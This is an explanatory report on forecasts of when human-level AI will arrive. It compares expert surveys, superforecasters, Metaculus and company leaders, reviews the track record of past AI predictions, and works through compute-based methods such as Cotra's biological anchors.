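*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the combined forecast in February 2026 was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020 the median forecast was about 50 years away. Over the year to February 2026, however, both dates moved later by two years.

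80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus definition both too strict and too lenient. Robotics lags behind other parts of AI, so a system that could transform scientific research might not qualify because it lacked dexterity. But none of the four conditions requires months of independent work or an original scientific idea, so a system could meet them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Such a system would fall well short of the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which is probably one reason the Metaculus date is so much earlier.

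### Leaders of AI companies

The people who run AI companies give some of the earliest dates. In January 2025, Amodei estimated 2026 or 2027. A year later he wrote in an essay that AI of this kind could be as little as one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in a July 2025 interview that there was about an even chance of AGI by 2030. Sarma and colleagues noted in early 2026 that some leaders of the main laboratories expected it within one to four years.

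These leaders have an obvious interest in sounding confident, since they need investors to pay for enormous data centres. They are also a self-selected group, since someone who thought AGI was a century away would be less likely to start a company to build it. But they see new models months before anyone else does, and they know what their researchers are about to try. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, while superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. The leaders' motive to exaggerate is a good reason to push their dates back somewhat, but not to ignore them.

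The earliest forecasts now come from outside the AI companies. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

### Why the dates are so far apart

One way to compare the groups is by how likely each thinks human-level AI is by 2031, the end of the period this report calls "imminent".

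| Group | Asked in | Milestone | Chance by 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | All tasks | About 20% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | All occupations | Under 10% |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, strict definition | Under 20% |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | Four-part test | Between 25% and 50% |

Forecasters disagree partly because they define AGI differently, but those who use the same definition also disagree. 80,000 Hours lists three groups that used Metaculus's four conditions for AGI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of unusually successful forecasters, gave about 28% by 2030. By January 2025, the Metaculus community gave 25% by 2027. Part of the difference may be due to ChatGPT, which came out after the 33 superforecasters had answered. But Samotsvety's members and Metaculus's users also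 take an unusual interest in AI, whereas the 33 superforecasters qualified through forecasts about politics.

Researchers in different parts of the field also disagree. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, and those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates with less uncertainty. Overall, the median respondent saw a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of human tasks within 25 years and 99% of them within 50, so going from 90% to 99% was expected to take as long as reaching 90%. This is a reason to expect later dates when a survey asks about all tasks. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The company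 researchers may know more, or they may have joined because they already expected such growth.

Individual researchers are also very unsure. The 2023 survey asked them how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do every task, and the median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. These medians suggest that a typical respondent would not have been surprised if machines reached that point as early as 2030 or as late as 2070.

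Disagreement between researchers is at least as large. When AI Impacts asked respondents, in identical wording, for the chance that machines would be able to do every task within 20 years, 15% answered 4% or less and another 15% answered 75% or more. For occupations, Adamczewski found that the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, so an average between them represents hardly anyone's opinion. Respondents did not seem to realise how divided they were. Only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task.

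A survey can find a wide spread of forecasts because each researcher is unsure or because confident researchers disagree. More questioning won't narrow the spread in the first case, but in the second, many of the researchers must be badly wrong, and it is worth finding out which ones and why. Sarma and colleagues think real disagreement would remain even if everyone used one definition, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

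### What expertise in AI adds

AI researchers know how current systems work, which methods have recently failed and which problems their colleagues consider close to solved. Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive also requires judgements about investment, chip production, robotics and politics, and few researchers have practised turning such judgements into probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not claim that their respondents are skilled forecasters, and they take how much the wording of questions changed the answers as evidence that even the averages are not an accurate guide.

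Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. The median respondent asked about fixed dates gave a 30% chance that machines could do every task within 20 years. Yet 80,000 Hours reports a median chance of only 10% that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, which is the same 20-year period. Since that job is included in "every task", the second figure should be at least as high as the first. When asked to name an occupation that machines would be among the last to take over, respondents most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), ahead of healthcare (56) and management (49). They may know best how hard their own work is, or they may, like most people, find it easier to imagine a machine doing someone else's job.

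Superforecasters, by contrast, are practised at giving probabilities, but most of their record comes from questions that resolve within a year or two, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to a technology with no precedent. In Wave 8, experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same weeks, and their median dates were three years apart, so knowledge of AI and skill at forecasting do not seem to lead to very different conclusions. The much larger gap between the panel and Metaculus probably has more to do with definitions and with who chooses to forecast AI than with differences between experts and forecasters.

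Accurate predictions of the next year of progress also don't show whose long-range date to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and the two groups did about equally well. Two forecasters can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about how long the remaining work will take once AI passes every test.

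## How accurate forecasts of AI have been

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI for almost seventy years, and many of those dates have passed. The best-known early forecasts were far too optimistic, but in the past few years most forecasters have underestimated progress.

### Simon, Minsky and *Life* magazine

In a 1957 lecture written with his colleague Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, announced that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). He added that in a "visible future" such machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for that, but he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty.

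*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traces the most quoted early forecasts to their sources. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the next sentence he said people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI. This defence is only partly convincing. Comparative advantage determines which jobs it is most profitable to give to machines, so people would have one in some jobs even if machines could do them all. Simon's forecast of what machines would be able to do by 1980 was wrong whether or not he meant human-level AI.

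Marvin Minsky, who later co-led AI research at MIT, wrote cautiously in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not reliable. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person* in *Life* magazine, quoted him as predicting that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied having said it. The article misspells the name of the robot Shakey, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and describes Shakey finding its way through a set of offices, though one of the robot's builders said his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach. Minsky later recalled sharing his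 colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could trace that remark only to 1981, so what Minsky believed in 1970 remains uncertain.

I. J. Good's forecasts are better evidence, because he published them himself. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put its arrival between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

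Most researchers were less confident than these quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50 years. The last group was right, since no such machine existed in 2022.

### The cluster at 15 to 25 years

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to replace such anecdotes with data from 257 published predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if the forecaster gave it a 50% chance. He used the dates of predictions about superintelligence or only partial AI without adjusting them.

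The forecasts often differed by fifty years, but many were for a date 16 to 25 years ahead. These included 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

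Their best-known conclusion, that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable forecasts, was a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, the spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread one that recorded whether the prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument. Good, Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again by who had made them:

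| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, and people outside the field gave much later dates. Armstrong thought the cluster at 10 to 25 years still appeared in every group but the last, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". The data also includes only published forecasts. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies two biases toward early dates: optimists are more likely to become experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

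Forecasts that keep putting AGI about twenty years away can be consistent, though they are suspicious and people often cite them as proof that forecasters are guessing. Someone who thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always give a median of about twenty years. She may be making a mistake, however, if she doesn't lower the 3.4% a little after each year without AGI.

Until AGI arrives, a forecast of it can be proved too early but not too late. A prediction for 1978 was plainly wrong by 1979, but nobody can yet show that a prediction for 2100 is too late. All 15 failures in the collection were therefore too early, and they would have been even if the forecasters had no bias. To find out whether people also expect AI too late, we have to look at milestones that AI has reached.

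### The 32 milestones

The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander graded the median forecasts. Six were too early and six too late. Only one milestone fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been almost sure that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, but it had not. They had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year Alexander says it did.

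The 2022 round asked the same questions to mostly different researchers, and their forecasts were inaccurate. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and none arrived later. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, a poker program had beaten a World Series champion in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five of the milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

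Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded right for a problem's difficulty. The medians he lists fit this suspicion. In 2016, 15 of the 32 were exactly ten years ahead, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five years ahead. If people always say "five to ten years" for a moderately hard task, their accuracy depends on when someone asks them, so much of the success of the 2016 forecasts may have been luck.

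Alexander's grades are also more than three years old, and one of the largest forecasting errors has become clear since then. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. AI has now done this, about forty years early. The 2022 respondents expected it in 2037, which was still at least a decade too late.

### Superforecasters and experts since 2022

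People with a record of good forecasts have also been inaccurate about AI. A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity included 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the results on the four AI benchmarks. The percentages are the chances each group had given to the result that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
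|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The table is strong evidence that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. Still, an event given a 2.3% chance will sometimes happen, and the four results are not independent, because better language models caused all of them. Both groups expected green hydrogen and carbon capture to advance faster than they did, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

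On the 38 questions that had been settled, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, they did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the algorithm.

One-year forecasts by people who follow AI closely have been more accurate. Epoch AI scored 421 people's forecasts of what would happen by the end of 2025. Half of these people expected human-level AI by 2030.

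| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
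| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group's forecasts for benchmarks were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. It made its large errors in forecasting what happens outside the laboratory, where revenue was far higher than it forecast and public concern was far lower.

### Todd's scoring of the past 18 months

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI results with forecasts made by several groups and by himself. Superforecasters had predicted the slowest progress, company leaders had predicted slightly faster progress than occurred, and AI experts fell in between. Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, expecting AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined $90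 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

The largest error was again in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea.

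Todd attributes his errors partly to a change in the trend. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether it would stay fast, so he forecast a rate between the old one and the new one, but progress stayed fast. He and most others were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. His comparison is informal, and he is not a neutral judge, since he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But public benchmark and revenue figures support his ranking of the groups.

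The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made a similar error within weeks. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the longest time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies doubling about every seven months, roughly the average rate since 2019, so the panel had in effect forecast that the recent acceleration would end. Todd had predicted six hours and thought in October that this was on track.

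Even people who work on measuring AI progress have underestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that in January she predicted AI would, by the end of the year, succeed half the time at software tasks that take humans 24 hours. By early March she thought 100 hours was more likely, because a model released in February had already reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. Her original forecast looks too low, but it may be impossible to say by how much.

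Company leaders have erred the other way. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded seven months later that this was not true even inside his own company. Todd's suggested correction is that what the leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen, or up to three times as long. Applying this rule to Amodei's January 2026 remark that AI smarter than almost everyone could be one or two years away gives a date between early 2027 and early 2032. But nobody has tested the rule over periods that long, and tripling a forecast matters far more when it is in years instead of months.

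### The grades for *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusual in making dozens of dated predictions about the path to superintelligence. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each measure, they calculated actual progress as a percentage of the pace the scenario predicted. They estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace, then revised this to about 75% in July, when they had more data.

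The predictions behind the average varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The time horizon grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether the prediction is taken from the scenario's model or from a graph published by mistake. Counting every prediction equally, instead of grouping them by category first, raises the overall February figure from about 65% to 75%.

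A slower pace pushes back the later dates in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, these events would come after 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff (the period between them) would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also adjusted the 65% calculation for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their own forecasts in February had it starting even later, with Kokotajlo's median date for AI taking over all coding in 2029 and Lifland's in the early 2030s.

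The grades are weak evidence about whether the takeoff will happen. In the scenario, progress accelerates sharply in 2027 because AI automates AI research, and results from 2025 could not test that. The grades do show that the scenario's near-term predictions were roughly right, though somewhat early, and few other forecasts from the spring of 2025 came as close. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the standard measures make the scenario look more accurate than it was. He compares the scenario with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the tasks AI completes there 80% of the time are more than 100 times shorter than *AI 2027* implied.

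### Whether to move long-range dates

No forecast of AGI has yet come true in a way that lets us score the forecasters, and the next test may tell us little about who is more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the probabilities the two groups gave that outcome, 91% and 99%, will be too close to show which group understood AI better.

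Accuracy on the questions that can be scored is a weak guide to accuracy on the rest. In the tournament, people with accurate short-range forecasts did not share a particular view of long-term risks. In Epoch AI's 2025 scores, neither people who expected human-level AI early nor those who expected it late did better.

Still, repeated surprises in one direction should affect a forecast, and how much depends on why the forecaster chose her date. Suppose that at the end of 2026 she expects AGI in 2050, and that she now believes AI is progressing 1.5 times as fast as she had assumed. If all the remaining progress is the kind that benchmarks measure, her 24 years shrink to 16 and the date moves to 2042. If she had allowed half of those years for abilities that benchmarks don't measure, such as learning a job over months as a new employee does, only the other 12 years shrink, to 8, and the date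 moves to 2046. If she always expected AI to pass the tests quickly and thought the real difficulty lay elsewhere, she has little reason to change her date.

Forecasters should avoid correcting for the same surprise twice. The panel's experts already knew about the progress of 2025 when they gave their median of 2050 this spring, so only later events, such as the autumn's mathematical proofs, are new evidence against it. Forecasters can also overreact. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Metaculus users moved their date for a basic form of general AI about 20 years earlier, then about 15 years later for no clear reason, then earlier again in 2022. Alexander warns that people use the poor record to justify adjusting forecasts in whichever direction they already favoured, with sceptics remembering the hype of the 1960s and believers remembering ChatGPT. Forecasters have made both errors, which supports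 a wide range of dates more than it supports an early or a late one. The case for an earlier date is strong, though, for a forecaster who put AGI at 2050 mainly because she thought original mathematics was decades away.

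## Forecasts from computing power

Surveys depend on people's judgement of how far AI still has to go. Some forecasters try to rely on judgement less. They pick a quantity that grows steadily and drives AI progress, and estimate how much of it a milestone requires. The usual choice is effective compute, and the method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that reaches the milestone.
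2. Project how much the largest training run will use in each future year.
3. Find the year in which the second figure overtakes the first.

If the largest run now uses *C* and each year's run is *g* times the size of the last, the largest run reaches a requirement *R* after

log(*R*/*C*) ÷ log *g* years.

Nobody knows *R*, so forecasters give it a probability distribution. The chance that the milestone can be reached by 2040 is then the chance that *R* is smaller than the computing power used in the largest run of 2040.

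### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which she wrote at Open Philanthropy. "TAI" is transformative AI, which she associated with a rise in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. To estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI, she looked for comparable amounts in nature.

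The lowest estimate is based on a human upbringing. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and a program that played the video game StarCraft was trained on 10,000 lifetimes' worth of play. She then ruled out amounts that companies could easily have tried already, which raised the median to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

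The highest estimate is based on evolution. Cotra assumed that since the first neurons, our ancestors were mostly like nematode worms, with 10²¹ alive at a time and each performing 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Between these she put three "neural network" anchors. They assume a model somewhat larger than the brain, using 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of its experience, and they take the amount of training data from trends in existing networks. They differ in the "effective horizon", roughly how much experience the model needs before it learns whether it did well. Predicting the next word takes about a second, while learning a profession might take years. With a horizon of 32 seconds and 22 trillion training examples, a median that one reader took from the report, the total is

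10¹⁶ × 32 × (2.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP,

close to Cotra's median of 10³¹.

| Anchor | Median requirement, using 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome (as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes) | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
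| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

Cotra combined these with forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* notes that her conservative inputs moved the median to 2090 and her aggressive ones to 2040.

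In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. She had originally pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, and that short training horizons might suffice for it. She had also overestimated the price of computation in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

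### What has happened since 2020

Developers have passed the lifetime anchor. Epoch AI estimates that the largest publicly known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the computation of a human upbringing. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year after 2020, matching that run with 2020 algorithms would have taken about 10²⁹ FLOP, which is above even Cotra's adjusted median. Yet Grok 4 was not superintelligent and did not transform the economy.

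This barely changes her forecast, but it is a bigger problem for the idea behind the anchors. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, and removing it would raise the weight on the nine-hour horizon from 30% to about 32%. But matching nature's computation is clearly not enough, so the amount we need depends on how much worse (or better) our training methods are than nature's. Cotra wrote that she chose her factor of a thousand "somewhat arbitrarily". On current trends, the largest training run should pass her next anchor, 10³¹, during 2027.

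Her other inputs are easier to check. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that she was about right on spending and chip prices but badly wrong on algorithms, whose efficiency grew by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she assumed. In total, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of nearly 700 over six years.

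The mistake was in the part of the forecast she had studied least. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, which showed that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise for it directly. Later work found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like image recognition. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained at the time that she spent her effort on the wrong parameters.

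The retrospective concludes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" and that the corrected method gives about 2030, in line with current opinion. That agreement doesn't confirm the new date. Measurements can show that Cotra's growth rates were too low, but nobody can check her estimate of the computing power required until transformative AI arrives. Opinion is also less settled than the retrospective suggests. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still said 2050 this spring, though for a differently defined milestone.

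### Where the curves cross now

Training compute is much easier to measure than the other growth rate in the calculation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of only fourfold to sixfold.

The usual estimate is that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates close to this. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold yearly reduction by tracking the model that reached each level with the least computation. Some of that reduction may come from training small models on the output of larger ones, which helps developers who are catching up more than those in the lead. Epoch AI's *The least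 understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and attributes much of the gain to better data.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 the largest run is still 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and measure effective compute by today's algorithms. With fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. To reach 10³³ takes

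log(10³³ ÷ (5 × 10²⁶)) ÷ log 15 = 6.30 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 5.4 years,

or until the spring of 2032. The last column of the table assumes that spending on the largest run stops growing after 2030. Compute then grows only as fast as chips improve for their price, about 1.49-fold a year.

| Requirement (effective FLOP) | Algorithms improve 3× a year | Algorithms improve 10× a year | 3× a year, spending flat after 2030 |
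|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | late 2029 | late 2028 | late 2029 |
| 10³³ | spring 2032 | autumn 2030 | mid-2033 |
| 10³⁶ | late 2034 | mid-2032 | early 2038 |

If some company has secretly completed a run ten times larger, every date in the first column moves about ten months earlier. Cotra's requirements can be compared with these after dividing hers by about 1,300, to account for six and a half years of threefold gains a year. Her nine-hour anchor becomes about 2 × 10³¹ and her one-year anchor about 8 × 10³⁴.

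The forecast date depends more on how much computing power is required than on either growth rate. For a requirement of 10³³, raising compute growth from fourfold to sixfold a year changes the date by ten months, and moving algorithmic progress from one end of Epoch AI's interval to the other changes it by less than four years. Raising the requirement from 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ changes the date by five years, and that range is a small part of the real uncertainty. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra's distribution covers more than 20 powers of ten. Even at 15-fold growth a year, 20 powers of ten would take 17 years to cross.

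An update of a successor model shows the same thing. In that model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023, AI could automate the whole economy by about 2040. In John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), assuming that effective compute grows 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold moves that date to late 2034. Lowering the compute requirement alone, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³², moves it to 2032. With both changes and some allowance for slowing investment, Crox arrives at about 2030. He bases the lower requirement on a guess that AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which he admits is hard to ground in data.

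### Electricity, chips, money and data

The dates in the table assume that the inputs keep growing, which would be very difficult at the higher compute requirements. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, starting from $1 billion today, a run would cost about $34 billion by the time effective compute reached 10³⁰, $820 billion at 10³³ and $20 trillion at 10³⁶. Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Crox expects the present pace to last only until around 2030, because few investors would pay for the next step unless AGI looked very close.

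Chip production is growing more slowly than the computing power of the largest training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, its share of new chips doubles each year, so a run that took 2% of a year's production would need more than all of it six years later. Leading companies have outpaced chip production by taking a larger share of the chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. But production can also jump. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes for Google doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

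Electricity mainly limits how quickly companies can build data centres. The largest are approaching a gigawatt, about what a million American homes use, and take about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so if the site achieved 40% of its peak for nine months, it could complete a training run of about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly 30 times Grok 4's. Meta plans a site two and a half times as large by January 2028. That would almost be enough for the 10³⁰ row of the table, but the 10³³ row would need about 80 such sites working on one model by 2032.

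Training compute has also grown because training runs have become longer, but this source of growth is nearly used up. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year, but that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense because better chips and algorithms arrive in the meantime. The largest runs should reach that length around 2027. After that, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies added chips faster.

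Data may also run short. One reader of Cotra's 2022 update cited an estimate that only about 3.2 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of public text were available for training, compared with the 22 trillion examples in her median case. Developers have responded by buying specialist data, generating data with models, and building practice tasks for reinforcement learning. So far the shortage has raised costs more than it has stopped progress, and OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data.

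A slowdown in compute growth might also slow algorithmic progress. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If many improvements work like this, part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from building larger models. Epoch AI expects the growth in training compute to continue through 2030, however, which would be long enough to reach the lowest requirement in the table but not the higher ones.

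### Whether biology or compute is the right guide

Yudkowsky dismissed Cotra's approach in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He did not trust the anchors, and he expected AI to come from a new method that a smooth rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. By analogy, more money would not have produced an aeroplane in 1800. The 2026 retrospective finds no such break with existing methods so far, but credits him for arguing that AI would come earlier than Cotra forecast.

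The human brain may be the wrong standard for estimating how much computing power a machine needs, and using it could make estimates too high or too low. A person can't get more experience without living longer, so evolution may have given us larger brains to make up for limited experience. A machine with plentiful data might then manage with a much smaller model. But people learn far more from each example than current models do, which suggests that a machine would need more training than comparisons with a human lifetime imply.

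Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, accepts most of these criticisms. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on Cold Takes, he defends the anchors as a way to bound the date. This is a better use for them, but the upper bound is not firm. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that Cotra counted only the computation inside animals' brains, while repeating evolution would also require simulating the world the animals lived in. Cotra replies to such doubts that engineers rarely need as much computation as nature used. The StarCraft program used less computation than she thought all our ancestors' nervous systems performed in one second, yet it could do far more than a primitive jellyfish.

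A more serious possibility is that AI needs something other than more compute. If no amount of training with present methods would let a model master an unfamiliar job over several months, the curves could cross with little effect. Cotra's 10% for "none of these" covers this case, and she thought 25% would also be defensible. Larger models have kept improving since then, which counts in her favour. But Epoch AI notes that AI also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. The size of the largest training run may therefore be becoming a worse guide to progress.

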